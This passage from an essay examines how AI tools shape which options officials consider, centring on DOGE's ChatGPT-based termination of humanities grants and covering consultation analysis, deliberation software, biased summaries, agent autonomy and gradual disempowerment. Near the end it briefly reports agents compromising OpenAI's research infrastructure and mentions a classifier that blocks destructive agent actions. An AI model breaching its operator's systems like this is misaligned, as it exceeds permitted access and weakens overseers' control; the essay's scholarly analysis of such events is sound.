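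The grant holders sued, and the lawsuit brought out the prompt, the spreadsheets and sworn testimony from the people who used them. Most of the facts below come from two court documents. *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026) is the decision of a federal judge in New York. The American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026) is one side's account, though it cites an exhibit or testimony for almost every point.

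### Four questions about the same grants

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 and gave its chair the final say on grants. Experts review each application, staff make recommendations, and a council that includes 26 private citizens advises the chair. Adam Wolfson, a senior NEH official, testified that chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. In about two decades at the agency, he could recall only "a couple" of terminated grants, and his examples involved grantees who had broken the terms of their grants.

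In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end grants related to "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), as far as the law allowed. A second order targeted "gender ideology". Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) rated each award made since January 2021 as high, medium, low or N/A for its connection with the subjects in the orders. This review produced a list but no cancellations.

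On 12 March Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, two young employees of DOGE, the "Department of Government Efficiency" that Trump had set up to cut spending, met the agency's leaders. Neither had worked in government or judged humanities projects before. Fox had already searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "equality" and "gay", and had sorted grants into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". He then went back to the 1,162 grants that staff had rated N/A and submitted each one to ChatGPT.

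Fox's prompt began, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told ChatGPT to respond "factually in less than 120 characters", starting with "Yes." or "No." and adding a brief explanation. The plaintiffs' filing also includes a final instruction, missing from the judge's quotation, to avoid the phrases "this initiative" and "this description". The prompt then gave the short project description from the staff's spreadsheet, but not the application or the reviewers' comments. Fox did not define DEI in the prompt and was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

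The question had changed by the time it reached ChatGPT, and it changed again afterwards.

| Who asked | What they asked about a grant | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| The president's January order | Did it fund someone to "provide or advance" DEI? | On the list or not |
| NEH managers, to their staff | Does it promote DEI or the other listed subjects? | High, medium, low, N/A |
| Fox, to ChatGPT | Does it relate at all to DEI? | Yes, no |
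| Fox, to the agency's leaders | Does it seem not to conflict with the administration's priorities? | Keep, cancel |

A grant could get "N/A" on the staff's question and "Yes" on Fox's without anyone making a factual mistake. One of the 1,162 grants paid for a documentary about the Colfax Massacre, in which a white militia killed Black Americans in Louisiana in 1873. ChatGPT's answer was that the film related to DEI because the event affected Black civil rights. That is fair for a question containing the words "at all", but it doesn't show that the film advances a DEI programme.

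Other answers are hard to defend on any reading of the question. ChatGPT's answer was "Yes" for digitizing Boston Pops concerts from 1958 to 1979, on the grounds that sharing cultural heritage promotes diversity. It was also "Yes" for an edition of the laws of ancient Rome and for a whaling museum's whale skeleton pavilion, whose description contained the word "inclusive".

McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have guessed what its user wanted and supplied reasons to please him. That is possible, but she cited no test of it. The question's wording alone may explain the answers, since almost any humanities project touches on some group, culture or piece of history. Someone could check by giving the same model the same descriptions with the staff's question and four ratings.

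### A reason for the wrong choice

In van Fraassen's terms, the contrast class for each of ChatGPT's explanations was "relates to DEI" and "does not relate to DEI". An explanation of that contrast gives no reason to cancel a grant rather than keep it. But Fox copied the explanations word for word into the "DEI Rationale" column of the spreadsheet he used to pick grants for termination, where they served as reasons to cancel. Nobody had asked for a reason to keep a grant, and the 120-character limit would have left little room for one.

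Fox also marked grants "Yes" whether staff had rated them high, medium or low, with the note that the NEH had identified DEI involvement. A grant that staff thought barely touched on DEI therefore looked the same as one they thought was mainly about it.

The combined spreadsheet marked 1,057 grants as DEI, but that number includes the grants that staff had flagged, so it is not a share of the 1,162 that went to ChatGPT. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, neither staff nor ChatGPT had flagged about 400 other grants. If all of those went to ChatGPT, it answered "Yes" for about 760 of the 1,162, or roughly two-thirds.

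### What a "No" was worth

A grant could still be cancelled after a "No". Fox and Cavanaugh treated the remaining grants from the Biden years as wasteful unless they fitted the new administration's aims. One grant they added to the list paid for Holocaust education at Seton Hall University. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chair, testified that he considered it neither DEI nor waste. In all, DOGE listed about 1,477 grants "to cancel". Only about 40 from the Biden years survived, mostly archival projects such as the papers of George Washington.

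So ChatGPT's answers may have changed few outcomes. They mattered most for whether a grant could be spared. The agency's leaders could ask DOGE to spare a grant only if it did not relate to DEI, and only if it concerned the American Revolution or cancelling it would reflect badly on the administration. A mistaken "Yes" on DEI could therefore disqualify a grant that the leaders could otherwise have asked DOGE to spare.

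The default also favoured cancellation. On 31 March Fox asked McDonald and Wolfson to pick out the N/A grants that seemed not to conflict with the administration's priorities, and said DOGE would cancel the rest. If they had done nothing, DOGE would have cancelled all of those grants. DOGE controlled both the proposal and the default, whereas the setter in Romer and Rosenthal's model controls only the proposal.

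McDonald objected the next day. He wrote that the N/A projects were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI", and that DOGE had no justification for cancelling a grant if the rationale made clear that the grant had no DEI component. He did not know that ChatGPT had written the rationales. When lawyers later showed him some, he said several made no sense. But he also conceded in his email that "it's your decision", and Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox both rejected the recommendation.

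The grantees got a form letter on which DOGE had typed McDonald's name at the bottom. It cited the agency's changed priorities and an executive order that, according to the American Council of Learned Societies, did not mention the NEH. The letter left out ChatGPT's rationale for flagging each grant, which went to the people choosing what to cancel. The whaling museum therefore had little chance to dispute the claim that a whale skeleton was DEI.

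### Terminate or modify

DOGE sorted the grants into two lists, "to cancel" and "to keep", although an executive order of 26 February had directed agencies to "terminate or modify" grants where appropriate. Under that order, an official might have cut a budget, dropped one event from a programme, or asked a grantee to revise the plan.

The NEH's statute provides other responses when a grantee substantially fails to do what the money was for. The chair can count the failure against future applications, stop the project from using the agency's name, or require a published disclaimer. Nobody had found that these grantees had failed, so the provisions don't fit this case exactly, but they show that Congress had considered milder responses than taking back a grant. DOGE could also have read the applications or asked the grantees a question before deciding.

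Leaving out "modify" seems to meet the three-part test for a nondecision, which requires an identifiable option, a barrier and somebody who gains. The option was identifiable because the president had signed an order that named it. The two lists and the pace were barriers. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE moved fast so that employees could not drag their feet. DOGE gained because it wanted quick savings, and McDonald described the goal as a "clean slate".

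The weak point is that the barrier may not have made a difference. People who want a clean slate would probably have left a "modify" column empty. Adding an option to a screen helps only officials who would use it, and there is little sign that Fox or Cavanaugh would have used one.

The test fits the main dispute even less well. McDonald raised the option of keeping the N/A grants in writing, and DOGE turned it down. That open decision belongs to the first face of power, and much of this case was simply command. Bachrach and Baratz's narrower terms describe parts of it. Fox told McDonald that there was "pressure from the top" and that DOGE would prefer him to stay on its side, but that he should say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that there had been no pressure from the White House and that the claim was a tactic. Fox's message looks like manipulation combined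 with a veiled threat.

The grantees' position was closer to a nondecision. They could not object to the cancellations beforehand because they did not know about them. But the first of them sued on 1 May, within a month, so the barrier only delayed their complaint.

### The court on who chose

On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grantees without a trial, finding that the facts that mattered were not in dispute. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment by penalizing particular viewpoints, violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and exceeded DOGE's legal powers, because Congress had given it no authority over NEH grants.

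The government had argued that if anyone classified grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT did, and Fox called its answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this. She found that DOGE had selected the tool, written the prompt and defined the criterion, which was whether a grant "relate[s] at all to DEI". DOGE then adopted the results. Neither Fox nor the government could name one grant whose funding Fox had kept after reading ChatGPT's rationale and disagreeing with it.

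Fox was therefore the operator in this case, and he and Cavanaugh also did the official's job of deciding. He set the criterion but didn't define its main term, DEI. He testified that any grant about a specific minority group was DEI. That would cover the Colfax documentary but not the Boston concerts, so ChatGPT's looser reading seems to have added grants that his own would not. He fully controlled the question and the permitted answers, but only partly controlled how the model sorted the grants. This doesn't weaken the finding much, because he could have checked the answers and chose not to.

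The case for letting political appointees write such questions is reasonable, since voters can remove a president but not the staff who rate grants, and those staff may have biases of their own. The government defended the cancellations as a lawful way to carry out the president's priorities. But in this programme Congress had named the official who decides, and the two men who wrote the lists were officially advisers, so DOGE would have had the same problem if Fox had used interns instead of ChatGPT.

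The judge ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The American Council of Learned Societies told grantees to continue their paperwork, because the government must comply with the ruling during the appeal.

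### "Munchable" contracts

DOGE used a similar method at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. ProPublica (2025), in *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*, reported that software engineer Sahil Lavingia wrote a program to find contracts the department could cancel. The program passed the opening of each contract to a language model, which labelled the contract "munchable" or not.

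Lavingia's prompts were much more careful than Fox's in that they spelled out what the label meant. They excluded direct patient care from "munchable," for example, and included work that the department's own employees could easily do. But the model had no information about who those employees were or what they could do, so its answers on that point were guesses. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth a tiny fraction of that.

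The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. The VA said its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling any. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the department had cancelled, but that doesn't establish that the program caused the cancellations. Lavingia acknowledged that the program made mistakes and said people should not simply act on his code's output.

In both cases the user of the list saw a label with two values. Defining the label fixes only part of this problem. Suppose a hospital could replace a contractor with its own staff, but only after a year of hiring. Both "munchable" and its opposite would be defensible labels, but the sensible course might be to extend the contract for a year and then end it, which neither label suggests. The VA's review was a better safeguard than anything at the NEH, provided the reviewers felt free to propose something other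 than cancelling or keeping a contract.

### Nuclear war, present policy or surrender

Civil servants wrote such questions long before they had chatbots. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, complained in his memoir *White House Years* (1979) about papers that seemed to offer a president several options but left him only one he could accept, usually the one in the middle. He joked that the classic paper would offer a choice between nuclear war, present policy and surrender.

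An explanation of why present policy is better than either alternative would be true and easy to write, but useless to a president considering a small change to that policy. Kissinger wanted departments to send up real alternatives instead of a single agreed recommendation. But he also chaired the committee that reviewed their papers before Nixon saw them, so his remedy for the departments' control over the options gave him much of that control.

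A president can see that two of the three options are absurd and send the paper back. Fox's question had no absurd answer to raise suspicion, and "Yes" and "No" logically cover every possibility. Choosing that question, and treating one answer as a reason to cancel, narrowed the options.

### What the machine added

The most obvious difference is volume. One person spending ten minutes on each of the 1,162 descriptions would need 194 hours, or nearly five full-time weeks. DOGE had less than three weeks between its first meeting at the NEH and the first termination letters.

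ChatGPT gave Fox a sentence for each grant that read like an individual judgment, on subjects he knew nothing about. Speed alone doesn't explain why he used it, since the agency's staff had already rated the same grants and his keyword search was faster than any chatbot. But the staff had rated these grants N/A, and a keyword search produces only a match. Someone scrolling through a thousand of ChatGPT's sentences could easily suppose that a reviewer had considered each project.

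A single prompt also repeats its flaw in every row. Twenty reviewers who got the same badly worded question would interpret it in different ways, and one of them might ask what "at all" meant. (This is an inference, and reviewers under enough pressure might say nothing.)

AI made less difference to who held power. DOGE's leaders wanted cuts before anyone used ChatGPT. Cavanaugh and Fox could overrule the acting chair without it, and they cancelled hundreds of grants that it had not flagged.

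### The prompt as evidence

A senior official who wants a loaded option paper can ask for it by telephone and leave no record. A spreadsheet preserved Fox's question, along with the text he submitted and the answers he got, so a judge could read exactly what he had asked. That record is much better evidence for studying agenda control than researchers had in Springdale or New Haven.

But a prompt is useful only if somebody outside the office can get it. The government first gave the court 27 documents as the complete record of its decision, and none of them mentioned AI. After the judge ordered it to search again, it produced about 3,700 more. Without that order, the official record would have contained only the NEH's own material, and a reader could easily have concluded that the NEH had chosen the grants itself.

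Even a complete prompt can omit the most important person, the one who wanted the answer. Fox took direction from Cavanaugh, who described Steve Davis, a more senior DOGE official, as "effectively" his manager. Tracing Fox's question back to whoever wanted it answered requires emails and testimony as well as the prompt.

A prompt also does not show how the model responded to it. ChatGPT's rationale for flagging a history of the plastics industry begins with "This description", which the prompt had forbidden, and is almost 180 characters long instead of 120. Either the model did not follow the prompt or Fox used more than one version of it. To have a reliable record, an agency would need to keep the prompt, the input text, the model version and every answer.

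### Asking for more options

Officials can also use software to lengthen a list. In 2015, while deciding how to regulate Uber, Taiwan's government took part in a public consultation that used a program called Polis. Anyone could write a short statement for others to vote on. Polis then used machine learning to group people who voted alike and pick out statements with support across the groups. Officials could learn that people who disagreed about Uber agreed on certain rules for it.

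This is only a partial counterexample to the NEH case, because the organizers still chose the topic and could moderate what appeared. But people wrote the statements that the software sorted, and a participant who thought the listed statements missed the point could add one, which McDonald could not do with DOGE's two lists.

Fox could have used ChatGPT to similar effect with a different prompt. He might have asked for the strongest reasons to keep and to cancel each grant, the agency's other options, and any missing information. The model had so little text that its answers would have been unreliable, but a reply of "read the application" would have been more useful than "Yes".

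### Cases that reach a court

Lawsuits are a skewed sample of how officials use AI. People sue when they have lost a lot and the decision looks indefensible, and nobody sues over a prompt that helped an official notice a better option. The decision in the NEH case hurt more than a thousand people and organizations, some of them large organizations that could pay for lawyers. A chatbot that cut a minister's briefing from five options to three might harm more people without anyone knowing enough to complain.

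The examples in the ruling are a selection too. McMahon chose the Boston Pops and the whale skeleton because they illustrate how incoherent the classifications were, but they don't show how common such errors were. To estimate that, someone could draw a hundred rows at random from Fox's spreadsheet and ask several reviewers to judge each answer. To find out how often officials write narrow questions, a researcher would need prompts from agencies that nobody has sued.

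## Can an AI system set the options itself?

At the National Endowment for the Humanities, Fox told ChatGPT to answer "Yes" or "No", so he fixed the possible answers. An official who asks an open question gives up more control. If the caseworker in the benefits office types "What could I do about this claim?", a language model writes the list of options, and perhaps neither the developer nor the operator decided what should be on it.

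An AI system can set the options by generating them, ranking them, leaving some out, or determining which matters reach a person at all. A single reply can do several of these. The caseworker has a better chance of catching some than others.

| What the system does | Example in the benefits office | What the caseworker can check |
|---|---|---|
| Generates options | Suggests suspending, continuing or asking for payslips | Whether each suggestion is lawful and sensible |
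| Ranks options | Puts "suspend" first | Whether she agrees with the order |
| Leaves options out | Never mentions correcting the record | Nothing, unless she already knows the procedure |
| Decides what reaches her | Closes the claimant's complaint as a duplicate | Nothing, unless someone tells her about the complaint |

### Drafting what a group might agree on

The best evidence on generating options comes from *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment in group discussion using a system called the Habermas Machine. Small groups of UK residents, usually five people, considered questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote an opinion. The system drafted several statements that the whole group might endorse, and the participants ranked them. They then criticised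 the winning draft, and the system wrote new versions for them to rank.

In one part of the study, 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, a fellow participant who had some training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Participants preferred the system's statement 56% of the time. Outside judges found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view. The mediators were amateurs and couldn't revise their drafts after criticism, so the experiment doesn't show how the system would compare with a professional.

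People's opinions also changed. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the difference between the shares of a group on each side of a question. Agreement grew by about eight percentage points on average after discussion through the system, but did not change in groups that only read and rated each other's opinions. In an online citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making asylum easier rose from 39% to 51%.

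Those shifts could mean that the drafts were slanted. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards "agree" when more of their drafts leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. The check is useful, but it only measures how much each statement agrees or disagrees with the question. If every draft on prison numbers left out treating addiction outside prison, the omission might not show up as a lean in either direction.

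The participants did not choose the questions either. The researchers had a language model generate questions from a few examples, then vetted the results and kept about 5,500. A participant who thought a question missed the point could say so in a critique, but the procedure had no step for replacing the question.

*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay on the same system, describes the system's outputs as proposals that participants may criticise, refine and reject. That gives participants more power than the voters in Romer and Rosenthal's model, who could only say yes or no to a budget. Criticism raised the weight of the minority's opinions from 0.29 in the first drafts, equal to the minority's share of the group, to 0.36 in the revised ones. Participants still have less power than they would with a right to amend, because the system writes the revisions.

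### An election with predicted votes

Participants in these experiments ranked only the drafts that the system showed them. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* describes how the system chooses those drafts. The Habermas Machine might write 32 drafts. A second model, trained on people's earlier ratings, predicts how each member of the group would rank all 32, based on the opinion that person wrote. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the group sees the winner or a few of the leaders. When the researchers tested the system with different parts removed, they found that this simulated election contributed most to people's approval of the statements.

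The system can eliminate most of the candidates before anyone votes. The rule for combining preferences partly determines which ones survive. An earlier version of the system used predicted scores instead of rankings, and its designers tried several rules, from one that counts everyone's score equally to one that considers only the least satisfied person. Suppose five people would give draft X scores of 7, 7, 7, 7 and 1, and would all give draft Y a 5. The first rule picks X, which has the higher total, 29 against 25. The second picks Y, because its lowest score is 5 and X's is 1. Under either rule, the system could truthfully explain that the draft it shows has the most support as measured by that rule.

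A fair rule also needs accurate predictions. The same essay warns that a model may misjudge people who struggle to express their views or write in non-standard English. Their predicted votes would count equally but might go to drafts they don't prefer.

Critics have also questioned the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Palomo Hernández's argument that the target, the training data and the method of aggregation each encode a view of what deliberation is for. It also reports Volpe's objection that Habermas did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues answer part of this criticism by saying that people may endorse a statement that records their disagreement. But the designers chose to reward approval, so a statement that most people dislike because it raises an awkward third possibility would do badly in the simulated election.

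### How a consultation lost some of its reasons

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI built a tool called Consult to help officials analyse the responses. Consult first reads them all and proposes a list of themes for each question. A language model then assigns each response to one or more themes.

In *Consult Evaluation*, Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025) tested the tool on a live Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. They work for the team that built the tool. Four policy officials revised the themes over several rounds, and six reviewers then checked the themes Consult had assigned to each response. They changed nothing for 60% of the responses. The average agreement score was 0.76, on a scale where a response gets 1 if Consult and the reviewer assigned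 the same themes, and 0.8 if Consult assigned two of the reviewer's three themes and no others. In an earlier evaluation, two human reviewers agreed with each other slightly more, at 0.81.

Reviewers may have agreed with Consult partly because they saw its answer before giving their own and worked quickly, taking a median of 23 seconds per response. But they spent longer on long answers, which suggests that they were reading them.

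Consult did much worse at detecting when the list was too short. It could label a response "Other" if the reason was not on the list, or "No Reason Given" if the person had not explained their view. Consult used "Other" 47 times, while the reviewers used it 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given". Consult had therefore recorded some people as giving no reason because their reason was not on the list.

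Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for a generally negative answer, or because they had overlooked a listed theme, so not all of their 793 uses indicate a missing theme. Even so, the gap resembles the fault-tree results, in which students left most of the missing causes out of "all other problems". A catch-all category seems to be a weak safeguard for a language model as well as for people.

The reviewers later re-examined many of these responses and concluded that Consult's original long list of themes had covered most of them. Those themes were therefore lost when the list was shortened. Consult first condensed the list and the officials then edited and approved the result, so the loss can't be attributed entirely to either. Afterwards the officials thought they should have trusted the original themes more.

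The officials had good reason to edit the themes, since they knew which decisions the consultation would inform. They split one theme about all protected characteristics, such as age and disability, into a theme for each characteristic. The change made the analysis more useful for those decisions, but fitting themes to decisions has the same weakness as fitting explanations to them. If a respondent thinks the government is considering the wrong decision, there may be no theme for that view.

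Makinson and colleagues call the effect on theme rankings negligible, because most themes moved by about one place or less after the reviewers' corrections. For one question, though, the corrections changed which theme ranked first. Consult had assigned theme A to 318 responses and theme B to 277, but after correction A had 250 and B had 329. The change would matter little to a policy team that reads the whole list, but a minister who remembers only the most common concern would remember a different one. The comparison also leaves out themes missing from the list, because they have no rank to change.

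### What summaries leave out

An official may also ask a model to summarise a file and then work out the options herself. Two audits published in 2025 compared such summaries with their sources or with each other.

Sam Rickman, in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, used the case notes of 617 people receiving adult social care from a London council. He made a second version of each record, changing only the person's gender, and had language models summarise both. Google's Gemma described men's health problems more often and more directly than women's. In one pair of summaries, it described the man as having a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility, and the woman as independent despite her limitations. Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference.

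A social worker who reads that the woman is independent may never consider giving her more hours of care. This is an inference, because Rickman tested the summaries and not the care decisions, but the experiments with slanted assistants suggest that such wording can influence readers. Rickman's results also show that an agency could unintentionally change what its staff see by switching models.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee examined 4,900 summaries from ten models. Many summaries dropped the limits on a finding, for instance by turning "this treatment worked in these patients" into "this treatment works". In a direct comparison, the odds of overgeneralisation were nearly five times as high for the models' summaries as for human ones. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem. A missing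 limit can hide an option from an official, because trying a treatment on a small group first looks pointless if the summary presents it as proven.

Omissions of this kind are easier to study than a missing button, because an auditor can compare the summary with the source. People who rely on the summary usually do not make this comparison, since it would take the time the summary was meant to save.

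### When an agent stops to ask

AI agents, systems that carry out a task over many steps, make choices that no one has listed in advance, and only some of these reach the user. In February 2026 Anthropic published data on this from Claude Code, its agent for writing software. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, according to findings quoted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a software vendor's summary of the same data, reports that the most common reason for stopping was to present a choice between approaches (35% of stops).

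That is a good sign, since an agent that never asked would leave people with less say. But an agent that stops to present a choice both raises the question and generates the options, and a user who sees two approaches may not know that a third exists. The figures also count only the times when Claude Code stopped, so they don't show how many choices it settled without asking.

People also give agents more autonomy over time. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, and Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* interprets this as a sign that they learn when to step in. Anthropic's post, reproduced in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), cautions that users must approve every action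 by default, so part of the change may come from people adjusting that setting as they become familiar with what Claude can do.

Anthropic has since changed that default for several of its plans, though not yet for large organisations. Under the new setting, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the user no longer approves each action. Instead, a model that classifies actions tries to block those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. This is a sensible way to limit damage to a computer, but it would probably do little about an agent that drafts a memo for the benefits office and leaves out the correction procedure, because writing an incomplete memo is neither destructive nor irreversible.

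Consult raises the same problem on a larger scale. The UK government announced in a press release that the tool would soon handle major consultations without officials manually reviewing every response, although they would still review the themes and how the responses were sorted. An official could then search for an unusual response but would no longer come across it by reading. In the Scottish evaluation, people who read the responses were the ones who noticed that the list was incomplete.

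### Who sets the direction of AI research?

If AI systems choose what to do next anywhere, AI laboratories are a likely place to find it, because they give their own systems more work and more freedom than most government offices would.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems. It reports that by mid-August 2026 the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. OpenAI sorted its agents' output into categories such as deciding what to work on, designing studies, building code and analysing results, and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share.

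OpenAI measured that share in tokens, the pieces of text a language model produces, so the share depends on length. "Drop the second project" is four words but might redirect a month of work, while a routine program can run to thousands of lines. A small share of tokens is therefore weak evidence of a small influence on direction. A stronger point in OpenAI's favour is that people had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

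Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Anthropic uses "leads" for a level of automation at which Claude does the work under human supervision. The figure alone does not show who chose the projects, because Claude could lead work that a person chose, assigned and reviewed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reported that in June Anthropic saw itself on a path where efficiency keeps rising and humans keep control of direction, though human review of code had become a bottleneck.

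Both reports are self-assessments. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Both companies also have reasons to appear to investors to be moving fast and to regulators to be in control. Even if their claims about direction are true, the four routes could still be open, because a researcher who sets priorities may choose from ideas that an agent proposed, using results that an agent selected and summarised. To check for this, a laboratory could record who first suggested each project, which suggestions nobody read, and how often researchers chose something that was not on an agent's list.

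### Governments that need fewer people

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extend the worry from single tools to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system trying to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, staff offices and serve as police and soldiers. If AI systems do more of this work, governments will need people less, and citizens will lose the leverage that comes from being able to refuse. Elections might continue, but citizens would have less power to back up their votes. They add that losing influence in one area could cause people to lose it in another, for example when companies use wealth created by AI to shape laws.

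This suggests one reason a list of options might stay short. In Springdale, the village board gave way to popular measures because it feared rival candidates. A benefits office adds "correct the record" partly because claimants complain, staff grumble and politicians worry about votes. If those pressures weakened, the office might never add that option, even if everybody knew it was missing. People might also never consider how much to delegate overall, because each step would look like a reasonable way to save time.

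One objection is that people would own the AI systems and could use them to protect their interests. A claimant with a capable assistant might find the correction procedure faster than any caseworker could. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that loyal assistants would be enough, since organisations that keep deferring to slow human judgment may lose out to those that don't. It is unclear how strong that pressure is in government. A benefits office has no competitor to take its claimants, although a finance ministry can still press it to cut staff.

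Another objection is that governments already support many people who have little economic leverage, such as pensioners and people too ill to work. Laws, habits and moral beliefs seem to have some influence of their own. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and most people expect to become pensioners, so we may not be able to infer much from their case about a society in which hardly anyone's work is needed.

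The argument is also a forecast, with no estimate of how quickly each step would happen. The cancelled humanities grants fit one part of it, since a chatbot replaced expert reviewers. But people kept the power in that case, which suggests a different danger, that a few officials could act without the many people whose consent they used to need.

### Before there are any options

Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI ethics often starts too late because much of the field assumes that "the relevant decision space has already been formed". For example, researchers who work on recourse study what a rejected loan applicant could change to get the loan, but not how the loan became the goal.

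Ji examines choices that shape a life, such as when a student picks computer science because AI makes the subject look valuable, while AI is also changing the entry-level jobs she hopes to get. Ji borrows a distinction between opting and drifting from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person opts when she faces a big decision and makes it her own, and drifts when she enters a new life through small steps without noticing the commitment. Ji argues that AI systems can make drifting look like opting, because the person accepts each recommendation freely.

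This can happen even when there are many options. If Ji is right, adding a button only partly solves the problem, because a tool could list thirty careers and still make one kind of success look like the obvious goal. Similarly, a minister who asks a model for ten ways to reduce overpayments could gradually stop asking what the benefit is for.

The argument fits the caseworker's decision less well. The law sets her goal, which is to pay the right amount, and she doesn't have to discover her values by suspending a claim. Ji offers examples and philosophical argument but no measurements, so it is hard to say how common the problem is. Ji accepts that teachers, parents and job markets have always influenced what people want, but claims that AI speeds up this influence and makes one path look settled before a person has tested it. Ji cites Lazar, and Passi and Barocas, for the related point that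 AI systems help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it.

### Can a system without interests hold power?

In most of these cases, nobody has shown that the AI system wanted anything. Consult had no reason to prefer a shorter list, and Gemma gained nothing by describing a woman as independent. People disagree about whether such a system can hold power or only carries the power of those who build and use it.

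Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that some AI systems do hold agenda-setting power. They compare an AI system with a company, which courts treat as an actor although it has no mind of its own, and they do not claim that AI is conscious or has moral standing. They say something functions as an actor when others must organise their behaviour around it, they treat its outputs as decisions that need a response, and they cannot easily bypass or override it. A market fails this test because it is only the combined result of many people's actions, while an AI system has boundaries and produces identifiable outputs.

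By this standard, the same software could be an actor in one office and a tool in another. A caseworker who can type in her own option can bypass the two-button screen. If the software accepts only "suspend" and "continue", and the staff no longer know how to work without it, she has to adapt to it much as she would to a strict manager.

The criterion may be too broad. Drivers organise their behaviour around a traffic light, treat red as an instruction and can't safely ignore it, but few people would say the light has power over them. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also list qualities that a traffic light lacks, such as opacity and the ability to combine information from many sources. These qualities make a system harder to predict and control, but they don't obviously turn influence into power.

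The opposing answer, which follows Lukes, is that power belongs to whoever could have arranged things differently. The Habermas Machine's designers chose to reward approval, and officials approved Consult's short list. The judge in the humanities case took a similar view when she rejected the government's attempt to attribute the classifications to ChatGPT. A practical advantage is that officials cannot blame the software.

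Attributing the power to the developer works less well when nobody chose the result. A developer can test a model for years without learning that it understates women's health problems in care notes. Someone is still responsible for checking, but it would be strange to say that the developer exercised power over a woman in London through a pattern nobody knew about. The debate about unintended power allows us to call this a bias in the procedure without claiming that either the developer or the model exercised power over her.

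Agents that act against instructions are a harder case. OpenAI reports discovering in July 2026 that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, which is hard to describe as merely carrying out the company's wishes. But people could still override the agents, since OpenAI shut down the service they were using for training and restored it with more restrictions. One such episode also doesn't establish that the agents had lasting interests of their own.

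When an option is missing, much of this can stay unsettled. The three-part test for a nondecision requires a barrier and somebody who benefits, but the barrier doesn't need intentions. A language model that never mentions correcting the record can be the barrier, and the agency that withholds the payments can be the beneficiary. An investigator would then need to establish where the list of options came from and who can change it. The list may have come from the model, but the claimant has to take his complaint to whoever can change it, which for now means the operator, the developer or the official who signed.

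## What do people have a right to have explained?

Philosophers and lawyers have argued for years about a "right to explanation" for decisions that involve AI. Most of them mean an explanation of the result, and it is less clear whether anyone has a right to learn who chose the options and why. If a benefits office suspends a claimant's payments over a payroll record, it can explain the suspension accurately without mentioning that it could have corrected the record. The claimant can't ask for a correction if he doesn't know it was an option.

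### What officials owe the public

Lazar (2022) gives the broadest answer in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*. He argues that people who govern through computational systems owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, and only partly to the person affected. Power over others threatens their freedom and equality even when it is used well, so it is acceptable only if it serves good ends, follows proper procedures and is held by someone with a right to it. A community cannot grant that right or enforce those procedures if nobody can find out what the powerful are doing, so the powerful must be able to explain their decisions.

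Lazar imagines a town that lets a computer pick 100 residents at random as litter constables and keeps no record of whom it picked. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up litter that you didn't drop. The town meant to give her authority, but she cannot show that she has it, so it is doubtful that her order gives you any reason to obey.

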